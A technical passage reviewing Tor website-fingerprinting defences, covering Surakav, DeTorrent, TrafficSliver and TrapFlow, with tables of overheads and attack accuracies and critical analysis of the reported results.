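
If the reference burst is 100 cells and δ is 0.4, the regulator sends between 60 and 140 cells. With 30 real cells waiting, it adds 30 dummies and sends 60. With 100 waiting, it sends all of them and no dummies. With 200 waiting, it sends 140 and keeps 60 for the next round.

A second mechanism lets the proxy skip its reply with probability q when the reference burst calls for a large reply but the proxy has no real cells to send. The client draws a new q between 0 and 1 for every page load. The proxy never skips when real cells are waiting, because that would delay them.

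The invented example below follows the proxy through five rounds with δ at 0.4.

| Round | New real cells | Waiting | Reference burst | Limits | Sent | Dummies | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6–14 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 60–140 | 140 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 30–70 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 12–28 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 48–112 | 48 or nothing | 48 or 0 | 0 |

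The website supplied 3, 200, 20, 0 and 0 cells over the five rounds, and the eavesdropper sees bursts of 6, 140, 70, 12 and possibly 48. The burst in round 2 is still the largest, but the proxy held back 60 of its 200 cells for later rounds. The eavesdropper doesn't know the reference trace, so a burst of 70 could be a small burst with padding, a large one cut short, or 70 real cells. The load uses 5 dummy cells for 223 real cells if the proxy skips the last reply, and 53 if it doesn't.

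The delay depends on the size of the reference bursts, which are drawn at random. Suppose an image of 1,000 cells is ready at the proxy. If the reference bursts are 30 cells each, the proxy can send 42 cells per round and needs 24 rounds, or about a second at the average gap. If they are 300 cells each, it needs three rounds.

Both mechanisms save overhead by leaking information about the real traffic. A burst that falls between the limits has exactly the size of the waiting data, and a skipped reply proves that the proxy had no real cells at that moment. An attacker who collects enough of these hints over a page load can still infer something about the page, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

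### Why Gong and colleagues ran the defence on the live network

In most earlier defence papers, researchers simulated the defence by editing recorded traces. That works tolerably for a defence that only adds dummies, but Surakav also delays real data, which changes the traffic that follows. If the regulator holds back 60 cells and one of them contains the link to an image, the browser requests and receives the image later, and the proxy has different data waiting in every following round. A recording made without the defence does not contain these changes, so a simulator has to guess them. Gong and colleagues concluded that current methods could not accurately simulate many of Surakav's mechanisms.

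They already had a platform for running defences live, *WFDefProxy*. It is a pluggable transport, so it shapes traffic between a Tor user and a bridge and leaves the rest of Tor untouched. According to *Maybenot* (2023), which describes a rival framework, WFDefProxy builds on obfs4, a transport for reaching Tor through bridges, and lets designers write defences in a general programming language. That gives them more freedom than frameworks that require a defence to be a small state machine.

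The WFDefProxy team ran FRONT, Tamaraw and Random-WT both in simulation and on the live network. The simulations predicted the attackers' success well but misjudged the overheads, in both directions. Live FRONT needed about 23% more data than simulated FRONT, while live Tamaraw needed 28% to 45% less. Tamaraw's time overhead was 21% on the live network, but earlier simulations had given figures from 51% to 242%. Simulated attack results can also be unreliable, as the simulated timing in Walkie-Talkie had shown.

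Live testing is laborious because every change of settings requires new recordings. The Surakav study used five open-world datasets of 70,000 page loads each and fifteen closed-world datasets of 10,000 each, half a million loads in all. Collecting them took more than two months.

### The test on live Tor

Gong and colleagues rented three servers. One was a private bridge running the defences, and the other two, in a different part of the world, hosted ten clients that loaded pages in parallel through Tor Browser. Each visit used a new circuit and a fresh browser with no stored files, and had up to 80 seconds. The researchers capped each client's connection at 120 megabits per second, about the global average for home users at the time, because rented servers have much faster connections than households.

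The monitored set was the top 100 sites of a January 2021 popularity ranking, with 100 loads of each. The other 60,000 sites came from further down the same ranking, with one load each. The attackers were all retrained on nine tenths of each defended dataset and tested on the remaining tenth, in rotation. Surakav's generator was trained on recordings from 2018, which suggests that its patterns need not be recent.

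Gong and colleagues ran FRONT and Tamaraw on the same platform as Surakav, with the same list of sites. Cui and colleagues complain that defence papers differ so much in their datasets, attacks and network conditions that nobody can compare them directly, but this study is an exception. Tamaraw sent an outgoing cell every 14 milliseconds and an incoming one every 4, instead of the original 20 and 6, because Tor's cells are smaller than the packets Tamaraw's designers had assumed. Gong and colleagues also raised FRONT's padding to bring its strength closer to Surakav's. Surakav ran in a light version with δ at 0.6 and a heavy version with δ at 0.4.

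The table gives the results for the two strongest attacks, with each pair showing the true positive rate and then the false positive rate. The last column applies Wang's formula to Deep Fingerprinting, assuming ten ordinary visits for every monitored one. This calculation leaves out wrong positives, and including them would lower every figure in the column.

| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok | Precision at r = 10 |
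|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96.2% / 0.5% | 96.7% / 0.7% | 95% |
| FRONT | 97% | 0% | 43.0% / 4.7% | 42.6% / 3.0% | 48% |
| Tamaraw | 121% | 26% | 15.2% / 1.2% | 13.0% / 0.5% | 57% |
| Surakav-light | 55% | 16% | 39.4% / 5.8% | 39.7% / 4.4% | 40% |
| Surakav-heavy | 81% | 17% | 8.1% / 2.7% | 6.3% / 1.0% | 23% |

The older attacks did much worse. K-fingerprinting identified less than 1% of monitored visits under every defence. CUMUL identified 11% against Surakav-light and less than 4% against the other defences, with false positive rates of 8% to 10%.

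Surakav-heavy did better than Tamaraw on every measure in the table. Attacks made fewer correct identifications and raised more false alarms against it, so their alarms would usually be wrong. True positive rates against Tamaraw were low, but more than half of Deep Fingerprinting's alarms could still be correct at r = 10.

According to the paper's abstract, Surakav needs "50% less overhead in data and time" than Tamaraw. That figure comes from adding each defence's data and time overheads, which gives 98% for Surakav-heavy (81% + 17%) and 147% for Tamaraw (121% + 26%). The difference is 49 percentage points, but the relative reduction is only about a third, both for the sum and for data and time separately. The sum is also an odd measure, since a user might mind extra delay more than extra data.

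The other headline saving, 42% less data than FRONT for Surakav-light, is also a difference in percentage points, between data overheads of 97% and 55%. The relative saving in overhead is nearly the same, at 43%. Surakav-light also adds a 16% time overhead, which FRONT does not. FRONT ran only at its raised setting, so the test did not measure how well it protects at a 55% data overhead, though it would presumably have protected less.

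### The same defence in a closed world

Surakav looks weaker on the closed-world datasets of the 100 monitored sites, which Gong and colleagues recorded to choose their settings. At the heavy setting (δ = 0.4), Tik-Tok identified 31% of page loads and Deep Fingerprinting 29%.

The makeup of the open-world test probably explains much of the large gap between 31% and the open-world 6%. Six in seven of the open-world traces belonged to unmonitored sites, so a classifier that is unsure of a trace does well to call it unmonitored, whereas in the closed world it has to name a site. An attacker who cares about catching monitored visits could lower the threshold for an alarm and get somewhat closer to the closed-world figure, but with more false alarms. The 8% is the result at one threshold, and the paper does not report results at others.

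In the closed world, Tamaraw protected better than Surakav-heavy. Tik-Tok identified 22% of Tamaraw's traces, though Tamaraw added more overhead (99% data and 42% time, against 67% and 27% for Surakav-heavy). Surakav did better only when Gong and colleagues tightened δ to 0.2, which cut Tik-Tok's accuracy to 13% with slightly less overhead than Tamaraw's. Surakav therefore beats Tamaraw at equal overhead in both worlds, but Surakav-heavy beats it outright only in the open world.

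### What the tolerance, the skipped replies and the clock each do

The tolerance δ has by far the largest effect. At 0, the regulator follows the reference trace exactly, except for skipped replies, with a data overhead of 120% and a time overhead of 36%. As δ rises, both overheads fall and the attacks become more accurate. At 0.6, the data overhead was about 44% and the attacks identified roughly 56% of loads. At 0.8, the figures were about 21% and 76%. Most of the protection disappears between 0.2 and 0.6.

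At a δ of 1, the regulator can send anything from a single cell to twice the reference burst, so it hardly changes burst sizes. The data overhead was 8%, and the attacks lost only about two percentage points of accuracy compared with no defence. The random clock was still running and pages still took 20% longer to load, so random gaps between bursts give almost no protection by themselves against these two attacks. The protection comes from controlling burst sizes, and the random clock is there to stop an attacker from using timing to get around that control.

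Gong and colleagues varied q with δ fixed at 0.4.

| Chance of skipping an empty reply (q) | Data overhead | Time overhead | Deep Fingerprinting accuracy | Tik-Tok accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 28% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 28% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 30% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 29% | 34.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 30% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| New random value for each load | 67% | 27% | 28.8% | 31.2% |

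Skipping adds no delay because it never affects real data, and probabilities up to 0.7 save a good deal of traffic for a modest loss of protection. Above 0.7, the attack's accuracy jumps. At 0.9, the proxy skips nearly every reply when it has no real data to send, so the replies it does send mostly contain real data. The random value performs about as well as a fixed 0.5, its average. Gong and colleagues kept it for simplicity, leaving δ as the only parameter for a user or Tor to set.

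The cap on the waiting time, ρ, matters least. Lowering it from 100 to 60 milliseconds raised the data overhead from 67% to 92%, because more rounds per second mean more padded bursts, and cut the time overhead by only four percentage points. Tik-Tok's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Raising ρ to 120 milliseconds changed almost nothing.

### Walkie-Talkie with generated decoys

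Walkie-Talkie needs a turn-taking browser and an up-to-date database of decoys. Gong and colleagues replaced both in GAN-WT, the variant that uses generated decoys. GAN-WT protected far better than Random-WT.

Surakav moves turn-taking out of the browser and into the network software, which collects data for up to 500 milliseconds and then releases it as one burst while the other side waits. The browser needs no changes, and Tor doesn't need to be told when a burst is over. The decoy generator was trained on 500 turn-taking loads of each of 100 pages. It has room for 1,000 bursts instead of 1,400, because turn-taking merges small bursts into fewer, larger ones.

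GAN-WT increased data by 86% and loading times by 22%. Tik-Tok did no better against it than Deep Fingerprinting, with a true positive rate of about 38% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. Surakav-light protected traffic about as well while increasing data by 55% and loading times by 16%. Surakav-heavy, with about the same overhead as GAN-WT, allowed a fifth as many identifications.

The likely reason is that Walkie-Talkie can only enlarge a burst. If a page has a burst of 300 cells and the decoy has 50 in that position, the eavesdropper sees 300. Surakav-heavy would send 70 and hold back the rest. GAN-WT also loses Walkie-Talkie's 50% ceiling, because it uses a new random decoy for every visit instead of fixed pairs. Gong and colleagues describe the variant as fully deployable, which is fair in that it needs no database, but they tested it only by editing recorded traces.

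### TrafficSliver, and splitting a disguised trace

The second variant starts from a different kind of defence, *TrafficSliver* (De la Cadena, Mitseva and colleagues, 2020), which sends one page load through several guards at once so that a malicious guard sees only part of it. The user's software first builds an ordinary three-relay circuit. It then builds shorter circuits through other guards to the same middle relay, and sends the same random 20-byte code along each so that the middle relay can link them. The user's software and the middle relay each divide the cells they send among these paths and put the cells they receive back in order, with the user's software instructing the middle relay how to divide the cells bound for the user. The defence adds no deliberate delays or dummy cells.

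How the cells are divided matters more than the number of paths. When De la Cadena and colleagues sent cells over five guards in strict rotation, a single malicious guard running Deep Fingerprinting still identified 93% of page loads, because every fifth cell of a trace forms much the same pattern as the whole trace. Their best scheme draws new random shares for every page load, such as 45%, 30%, 15%, 7% and 3%. It sends the cells in batches of 50 to 70 and picks each batch's path at random according to those shares. A page of 1,000 cells makes about 17 batches, of which the guard with the 45% share would see around eight and the guard with the 3% share quite possibly none.

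In simulations of this scheme with one malicious guard, Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy was 32% with two guards in use, 15% with three and under 7% with four or five. On the live Tor network with five guards, its accuracy was 8%, while k-fingerprinting, which also uses timing, reached 15%. The protection weakens as one attacker controls more of the five guards.

| Malicious guards out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
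|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting accuracy | 8% | 36% | 66% | 87% | 97% |
| K-fingerprinting accuracy | 15% | 36% | 56% | 81% | 97% |

De la Cadena and colleagues consider it very unlikely that one attacker would control three or more of a user's guards. But an internet provider that carries all the paths is already in the position shown in the last column.

Gong and colleagues combined the two defences as GAN-TS, in which Surakav shapes the traffic and TrafficSliver then splits it in random batches. They used only two paths because the Tor Project had already drafted a proposal to split traffic over two. They simulated the splitting on recorded traces and tested two attackers: a local eavesdropper who sees both paths, and a single malicious guard that sees one path and trains on slices of its own page loads. Each table cell gives the true and false positive rates.

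| Defence | Eavesdropper, Deep Fingerprinting | Eavesdropper, Tik-Tok | One guard, Deep Fingerprinting | One guard, Tik-Tok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficSliver alone | 96.1% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.7% | 11.6% / 1.4% | 22.8% / 2.0% |
| With Surakav, δ = 0.6 | 26.2% / 4.4% | 27.5% / 3.6% | 3.0% / 4.7% | 5.3% / 3.2% |
| With Surakav, δ = 0.4 | 2.3% / 1.2% | 1.5% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 0.7% / 0.4% |

Combining Surakav with TrafficSliver works well against an attacker at a single guard. Splitting leaves the guard with too little of the trace, and Surakav's random gaps remove much of the timing information that made Tik-Tok twice as successful as Deep Fingerprinting against TrafficSliver alone. Surakav's light setting is enough against this attacker, and the overhead is close to that of Surakav alone.

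The eavesdropper's results are harder to explain. This attacker sees every cell before the paths divide, so splitting should not change Deep Fingerprinting's rates from the 39% and 8% reported for Surakav alone, but they fell to 26% and 2%. Gong and colleagues do not comment on the difference. The simulated splitting may have given the two paths different delays, which would have changed the order of cells in the recording. A real eavesdropper close to the user would not see that reordering in outgoing traffic. Until somebody runs the combination live, the figures for Surakav alone are the safer estimate for this attacker.

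Splitting itself also looks less effective than it once did. Beckerle, Magnusson and Pulls (2022), in *Splitting Hairs and Network Traces*, designed improved attacks for three splitting defences, including the five-guard version of TrafficSliver, and Liang and colleagues report that a later attack weakened TrafficSliver significantly. The less protection splitting provides, the more the combination would depend on Surakav.

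### Limits of the 2022 test

Gong and colleagues ran the proxy on the bridge, the user's entry relay. This was the wrong place for it because they had to assume that the bridge's operator was honest. *Maybenot* describes the same limit for everything built on WFDefProxy, which protects against someone listening between the user and the bridge but not against anyone inside Tor.

The natural place to run Surakav is the middle relay, but Tor's developers have been reluctant to let relays delay real cells, because a relay that holds back cells for thousands of circuits at once could run out of memory. Tor's existing padding framework follows this policy, and the Tor Project's *Sponsor2 2019 outcomes* lists adding cover traffic without delaying real website content as one of the framework's merits. Surakav depends on delay, so moving it to the middle relay would require changes to Tor's code and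 protocol. Gong and colleagues believe that the move would not hurt Surakav's performance, but they did not test this. There is some reason to doubt it, at least for overhead, because the bursts would then pass through a busy guard on their way to the user and queue there with other users' traffic.

Congestion was low throughout, with the bridge serving only ten clients. Gong and colleagues say their overheads apply to such conditions. A public relay handles a varying number of users, and a backlog there changes when cells leave, which changes what the eavesdropper records.

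The dummies also never travelled beyond the bridge. This was deliberate, to spare Tor's volunteer-run relays from carrying half a million padded page loads, but it meant the test did not measure the load on the network. With the proxy at the middle relay, every dummy would also pass through a guard. If all of Tor's web users ran the heavy setting, and their pages resembled those in the test, guards would carry about 81% more web traffic than they do now. The 17% time overhead does not include the slowdown this would cause.

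## Training a defence against an opponent that keeps learning, 2023 to 2025

Surakav hides a page by delaying real cells, a practice Tor's developers discourage. DeTorrent, which Holland and colleagues proposed in 2023, never delays a real cell. Its neural network sets how many dummy cells to send while the page loads, and was trained against a second network that kept adapting to its output. Other designers have since tried to exploit the attacker's retraining by planting misleading patterns in the traffic used for it.

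### Padding by time slot

DeTorrent divides the first 50 seconds of a page load into 256 time slots and counts the incoming cells in each. Most of a page's traffic arrives early, so the slots start short and grow longer. For example, with ten slots whose end times doubled from 0.1 to 51.2 seconds, four would cover the first 0.8 seconds, whereas ten equal slots would combine the first five seconds into one count. In Holland and colleagues' tests, the Tik-Tok attack identified 43.2% of defended loads with equal slots and 31.9% with growing ones.

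The counts leave out the exact order and timing of cells but keep most of the information that identifies a page. A classifier given only the counts identified over 90% of undefended home pages. The counts also make training easier, because a defended trace is the real counts plus the dummy counts. Each added dummy raises the sum by one, which makes it possible to calculate how each choice of dummies affected the result. The blind perturbations needed a workaround for this calculation, because their generator had to pick positions in a trace.

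DeTorrent's generator is a recurrent network, which handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. For each slot, it receives the number of real cells in the previous slot, the time since the load began and some random numbers, then outputs the share of a padding budget to spend. It cannot use the current slot's count, which is unknown until the slot ends. For the first slot, the software picks a random number of dummies between 0 and 10.

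The invented example below follows five slots.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real incoming cells | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Dummies | 4 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| What the eavesdropper counts | 14 | 75 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

After 60 cells arrived in slot 2, the generator added 30 dummies to slot 3, which turned out to be empty. The dummies filled the pause that would have followed the burst. Different random numbers would have produced different dummies for the same page.

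The generator sets how many dummies go into each slot, and a simple rule sets when they leave. If a one-second slot needs ten dummies, the gaps between them are random and average a tenth of a second. The first dummy leaves at a random moment within the slot, because an attacker might otherwise spot the dummies by their position at the slot boundaries. The slots begin at the tenth cell of the page load, because the wait before a website starts to answer varies a lot. Extra dummies cover the part of the load before the slots begin.

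### One outgoing cell for every five incoming

Outgoing traffic tends to rise and fall with incoming traffic at a much lower volume, so it needs no neural network. The user's software adds enough outgoing dummies to keep one outgoing cell for every five incoming. Few recorded loads had a higher share of outgoing cells. A page with a higher share gets no outgoing dummies and keeps its unusual ratio.

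To apply the rule, the software keeps a running estimate of both rates. Each estimate goes up by k when a cell passes and is multiplied by e^(−kt) over t seconds without one. Holland and colleagues set k to 1, so an estimate falls by about 63% in a second without cells. If a burst pushes the incoming estimate to 50 while the outgoing one is at 4, the software sends six dummies to bring the outgoing estimate up to 10, a fifth of 50. Both estimates then shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays constant and a quiet spell never triggers dummies by itself.

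### Why fooling a classifier was not enough

Holland and colleagues found that training the generator against a website classifier, with a reward for every wrong label, gave an ineffective defence. A classifier draws boundaries between sites, and the generator only has to push a trace just across the nearest one. The classifier then shifts its boundary slightly and labels the trace correctly again. This can repeat without the generator ever learning to hide what makes a page recognisable.

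So they replaced the label with a position. Before the contest begins, a network called the embedder learns to turn each undefended trace into a list of 256 numbers, which works like a set of coordinates. Loads of the same site should land close together and loads of different sites far apart. The embedder learns from three traces at a time: an anchor A, a second load P of the same site, and a load N of another site. Its loss is

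L(A, P, N) = max( ‖f(A) − f(P)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(N)‖² + α, 0 ),

where f gives a trace's position and α is a safety margin, set to 1. If the squared distance from A to P is 0.5 and from A to N is 2, the sum is −0.5 and the loss is zero, so the embedder leaves these three alone. If N is only 1 away, the loss is 0.5 and the embedder moves N further off or P closer.

The embedder E then stays fixed while two networks compete. The generator G takes random numbers z and the real traffic x and produces dummies. The discriminator D sees only the sum and has to guess where the undefended trace would have landed. Both networks are scored on one number,

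‖ D(x + G(z, x)) − E(x) ‖,

the distance between the guess and the true position. Training changes D to make it smaller and G to make it larger.

Suppose two equally popular pages have positions 0 and 10 on a line, and the generator finds dummies that make page A look like the discriminator's current idea of page B. The discriminator guesses 10 when the truth is 0, so the generator scores 10. But the discriminator soon learns to recognise the pattern, and the score drops to 0. If the dummies instead make the two pages' traffic look the same, any guess between 0 and 10 is wrong by 5 on average, and more training can't reduce that error. The generator's lasting gains therefore come from making the pages' traffic overlap, which is also what protects against a retrained attacker in the min-max formulation.

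In each round of training, the program draws a batch of traces and random numbers, defends the traces and updates the discriminator. It then draws new random numbers, defends the same traces again and updates the generator. Holland and colleagues think the fresh random numbers keep the networks from fitting too closely to one set of dummies. They got the best results by updating the two networks equally often, whereas Surakav's training updated the discriminator three times for each generator update.

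DeTorrent's training only approximates a contest with a real attacker. In each round the discriminator takes one small step towards the best response, whereas a real attacker can train for as long as it likes on the finished defence. Measuring how well DeTorrent protects users therefore requires testing it against new attackers trained from scratch on its output.

### Results against retrained attackers

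Holland and colleagues used the varied pages that Mathews and colleagues had recorded (200 loads per site) and the Deep Fingerprinting home pages (1,000 per site). Both datasets cover 95 sites. They increased the padding of WTF-PAD, FRONT and the blind perturbations until every defence had a data overhead of about 90% to 100%. They also tested Spring and Interspace, two sets of rules that a genetic algorithm had evolved against Deep Fingerprinting for Tor's own padding framework. Interspace varies its rules at random from one load to the next, which Spring mostly doesn't do. All the tests were closed-world simulations, and the attackers trained on defended traffic.

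| Defence | Varied pages, Tik-Tok | Varied pages, Deep Fingerprinting | Home pages, Tik-Tok | Home pages, Deep Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Blind perturbations | 92.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 62.4% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| Spring | 51.4% | 46.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Interspace | 44.9% | 38.1% | not tested | not tested |
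| FRONT | 42.4% | 41.2% | 85.2% | 79.7% |
| DeTorrent | 31.9% | 30.0% | 79.5% | 74.5% |

On the varied pages, DeTorrent cut Tik-Tok's accuracy by 61.5 percentage points with a data overhead of 98.9%. This reduction was 10.5 points larger than that of FRONT, the next best defence. Against Deep Fingerprinting, the next best was Interspace, which trailed DeTorrent by 8 points.

On the home pages, DeTorrent was still the best defence at 88.8% overhead, but Tik-Tok identified four sites in five. Holland and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having five times as many recordings of each site, and to a single home page varying much less than ten different pages. An attacker can collect more recordings, so the 32% partly reflects how little training data the attacker had.

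Following Mathews and colleagues, Holland and colleagues ran DeTorrent ten times on every training trace. This raised the Tik-Tok attack's accuracy on the varied pages from 31.9% to 48.2% without any new recordings, so 48% is the better estimate of the protection. They expect the same method to work against FRONT but did not test it, so DeTorrent's lead over FRONT under this stronger attack is unknown.

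More padding improves DeTorrent's protection up to a point. As the data overhead rose from about 40% to about 210%, Tik-Tok's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.8%, but the last increase in the padding budget, from 5,000 to 7,000 incoming dummies, lowered it by only 4.9 points. Holland and colleagues attribute this to large, unusual pages that are hard to disguise by adding cells. DeTorrent also outperforms FRONT at lower overhead. The attack identified 54.3% of loads under FRONT's original settings, which added 59.5% overhead, and 43.8% under DeTorrent with slightly less padding.

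### New websites and a live bridge

A learned defence could fail on pages it never saw in training. To check this, Holland and colleagues split the 95 sites into groups of 50 and 45, trained DeTorrent on the first group and used it to defend the second. The Tik-Tok attack identified 40.3% of loads, compared with 39.6% when DeTorrent was trained on the second group itself. The generator had evidently learned something general about web traffic. But both groups come from the same recording campaign, so the test is better evidence of how DeTorrent handles unfamiliar sites than of how well it would work as web traffic changes over time.

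The live test partly fills that gap. In September 2022 Holland and colleagues loaded 250 popular sites 100 times each through private Tor bridges running DeTorrent, using a generator trained on the older recordings. Tik-Tok identified the site in 21.5% of the loads, and DeTorrent's data overhead was 88.8%. Tik-Tok's accuracy was lower than the 31.9% in simulation, but it also had to choose among 250 sites instead of 95. The paper gives no accuracy for undefended traffic recorded in the same way, so it is hard to say how much the defence reduced accuracy.

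DeTorrent takes little computing power to run. A rented server with two processors and no graphics card padded five connections at once while using less than half its capacity. The generator has about 86,400 parameters and takes up 358 KB, roughly a tenth the size of the compressed Surakav generator. Only the bridge or relay needs a copy. Training takes about an hour on one graphics card.

Deployment inside Tor is harder. A bridge that adds the padding can see the undefended traffic, as in the Surakav test. Tor's padding framework could place the dummies at the middle relay, but it can only run simple state machines written in advance, not a neural network. Holland and colleagues also expect that padding on this scale would slow Tor somewhat for everyone, even though DeTorrent itself does not delay real traffic.

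### Matching traffic at both ends

The same design can defend against flow correlation, another attack, in which someone records traffic entering and leaving the Tor network and looks for matching pairs. A match links a user to a website without any training on that website. Tor's original design explicitly left this threat out of scope.

For this version, Holland and colleagues dropped the embedder. The discriminator takes a defended entry recording and an undefended exit recording and predicts whether they belong to the same connection. Only the entry recording can contain padding, because dummy traffic exists only inside Tor. The discriminator has only two possible answers, and the researchers found that the problem of barely crossing a boundary did not arise.

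DeTorrent was tested against DeepCoFFEA, a neural-network attack that compares two traffic recordings window by window and combines the results by voting to decide whether they match. The strongest competing defence was Decaf, which pads a connection with timings copied from other people's recorded traffic. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, DeepCoFFEA found about 12% of the true pairs under DeTorrent and 29% under Decaf. (The paper's results section gives 13% and 30%.) DeTorrent used more padding than Decaf, 97% against 80%, but FRONT used as much as DeTorrent and DeepCoFFEA still found 34% of the pairs under it.

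The false positive rate has to be that low because there are so many wrong pairs. The test used 10,000 connections, which makes 100 million possible pairs, of which 10,000 are correct. A false positive rate of one in 100,000 therefore produces about 1,000 wrong matches. Under DeTorrent the attacker would also find about 1,200 correct matches, so a little over half of all matches would be correct, compared with about three quarters under Decaf. An attacker with many more connections to compare would do much worse in both cases.

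Users can run only one padding scheme at a time, so ideally one version would defend against both fingerprinting and flow correlation. The version made for fingerprinting resists flow correlation almost as well as the version made for that purpose. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, DeepCoFFEA found 32% of true pairs under the fingerprinting version and 30% under the flow-correlation version. The flow-correlation version does not protect as well against fingerprinting. Tik-Tok identified 45.8% of page loads under it, more than under FRONT.

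### The missing comparison with Surakav

Holland and colleagues left Surakav out of their comparison because it delays cells and DeTorrent does not. That is a fair way to find the best padding-only defence, but a user choosing between the two would want to know how much protection the delay adds.

Witwer's simulation of Surakav allows a rough comparison with DeTorrent because it used the same varied-page recordings. Tik-Tok identified 23.4% of page loads defended by Surakav at its looser setting and 31.9% of those defended by DeTorrent, with about the same padding. Going by these figures, making pages load 31% more slowly lowers Tik-Tok's accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. The reduction might be larger with a better generator, since Witwer's had trained poorly.

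DeTorrent is also largely untested against later attacks. When Liang and colleagues compared defences for TrapFlow, they included FRONT, Surakav and several others, but not DeTorrent. In their tests on a live bridge, Deep Fingerprinting identified 43.2% of the page loads defended by FRONT, while RF, an attack that counts cells in time slots, identified 82.9%. DeTorrent may do better than FRONT against RF, because it trained against a discriminator that also read time-slot counts. But it still leaves every real cell in place, so some drop in protection seems likely.

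### TrapFlow: a trap in the training data

TrapFlow aims to make a retrained attacker learn something false, whereas DeTorrent tries to leave it nothing useful to learn. TrapFlow borrows from backdoor attacks on machine learning, in which someone slips examples with a distinctive mark, called a trigger, into a model's training data. The model learns to connect the trigger with one label. It works normally on inputs without the trigger, but gives that label whenever the trigger appears, regardless of what else is in the input.

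Liang and colleagues turn this into a defence in three steps.

1. The defender picks a popular site as the target, say Google, and adds the trigger to loads of that site.
2. An attacker who records Google over Tor trains on these loads, and the classifier learns that the trigger means Google.
3. The defender adds the trigger to loads of all protected pages, and the classifier calls them all Google.

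Backdoor attacks on images often change the labels of the marked examples. The defender can't do that here, because the attacker labels the traces and won't label a YouTube trace as Google. A trigger is harder to teach when the labels are correct, so it has to be prominent. Liang and colleagues argue that a small trigger would barely change the features the network extracts from a trace, so the network wouldn't learn it.

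The trigger is a set of seven bursts of incoming dummy packets. In the version that assumes full knowledge of a trace, a search tries many random positions and keeps the best ones. The version for live use picks positions at random, and a small recurrent network sets the size of each burst based on the traffic so far. Both versions are designed to make the altered trace as different as possible from the original, as measured by a fast variant of the Levenshtein distance. The ordinary Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

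If a defence only inserts n cells, the ordinary Levenshtein distance is n wherever they go, because the two sequences differ in length by exactly n. That goal can therefore favour good positions over bad ones only where the fast version of the distance differs from the ordinary one. It does push the network to use its whole budget, which may be its main effect.

### What TrapFlow's attackers trained on

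Liang and colleagues tested TrapFlow on the Deep Fingerprinting recordings against eight attacks. Four were convolutional networks (Deep Fingerprinting, Tik-Tok, Var-CNN and RF), two were transformers, the design behind current language models (TMWF and ARES), and two were the older CUMUL and k-fingerprinting. With the heavy setting of the live version, no attack identified more than 7.8% of page loads. The reported data overhead was 73.7%, with no time overhead. With a light setting, which had a data overhead of 14.7%, no attack identified more than 18.2%.

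The protection depends on what the attacker has trained on. The table gives results for three of the attacks at the heavy setting. In clean fine-tuning, the attacker takes a classifier that has learned the trigger and trains it further on a few undefended page loads.

| Version of TrapFlow | Attacker's training data | RF | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Undefended loads only | 17.1% | 11.9% | 15.2% |
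| Full knowledge | Trigger on the target site's loads | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Live | Trigger on the target site's loads | 5.8% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Live | The same, then clean fine-tuning | 22.1% | 28.5% | 21.3% |
| Live, improved trigger | The same, then clean fine-tuning | 9.2% | 9.6% | 9.7% |

The improved trigger also gives the defended trace burst statistics like the target site's, so a classifier cannot unlearn the trigger without getting worse at recognising the target. Liang and colleagues tried three other countermeasures against the live version: deleting incoming cells at random, filtering out suspicious training traces and training for longer. These did little, with a best result of 14.1%.

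The table omits the most obvious attacker, one who records all 95 sites through the working defence. In these simulations, only the target site's loads carry the trigger in the attacker's training data, while every load carries it in the test. But in real use, TrapFlow adds the trigger to all protected pages, and a relay cannot tell an attacker's visits from anybody else's. An attacker who recorded all the sites this way would therefore have training data in which loads from every site carry the trigger, each with the correct label.

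The trap works only if the trigger is a clue to the target site. The trigger is a perfect clue to Google when only Google's loads carry it, but once every site's loads carry it, it no longer helps identify the site, and training pushes the classifier to use the rest of the trace. The remaining protection comes from seven large bursts of padding in random places. It might be considerable, but the table measures a different defence. Liang and colleagues argue that retraining strengthens the link between trigger and target, but this is true only while other sites' loads reach the attacker without the trigger, for example during an early phase when the defender marks the target alone. The trap would then work until the attacker next collected recordings, which attackers have to do regularly anyway because websites change.

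In a live test, Liang and colleagues ran TrapFlow on a private bridge with the WFDefProxy platform and recorded 100 loads of each of 100 sites. RF identified 6.6% of loads, Deep Fingerprinting 2.2%, Tik-Tok 8.8% and Var-CNN 12.1%, and pages took only 1.2% longer to load. These are strong results against an opponent that has adapted to the defence if the attackers trained on loads that all carried the trigger, but Liang and colleagues do not say in the main paper whether they did.

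### What TrapFlow costs

The overhead figures are also hard to accept. The heavy setting inserts 20,000 incoming dummies per load, and Liang and colleagues report an overhead of 73.7%. On the same home-page recordings, Holland and colleagues' budget of 1,500 incoming dummies per load produced an overhead of 88.8%. At that rate, 20,000 dummies should add roughly ten times the real traffic. Either the software adds far fewer cells than stated, or the overhead is far higher than reported.

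The number of dummies also matters for the accuracy results. If 20,000 dummies are spread evenly over seven bursts, each burst has about 2,860, so two bursts would more than fill the 5,000 places that the Deep Fingerprinting network reads by default. Much of the real page could then fall outside the network's input, and a classifier with a longer input might recover it. Holland and colleagues doubled the input to 10,000 for a similar reason.

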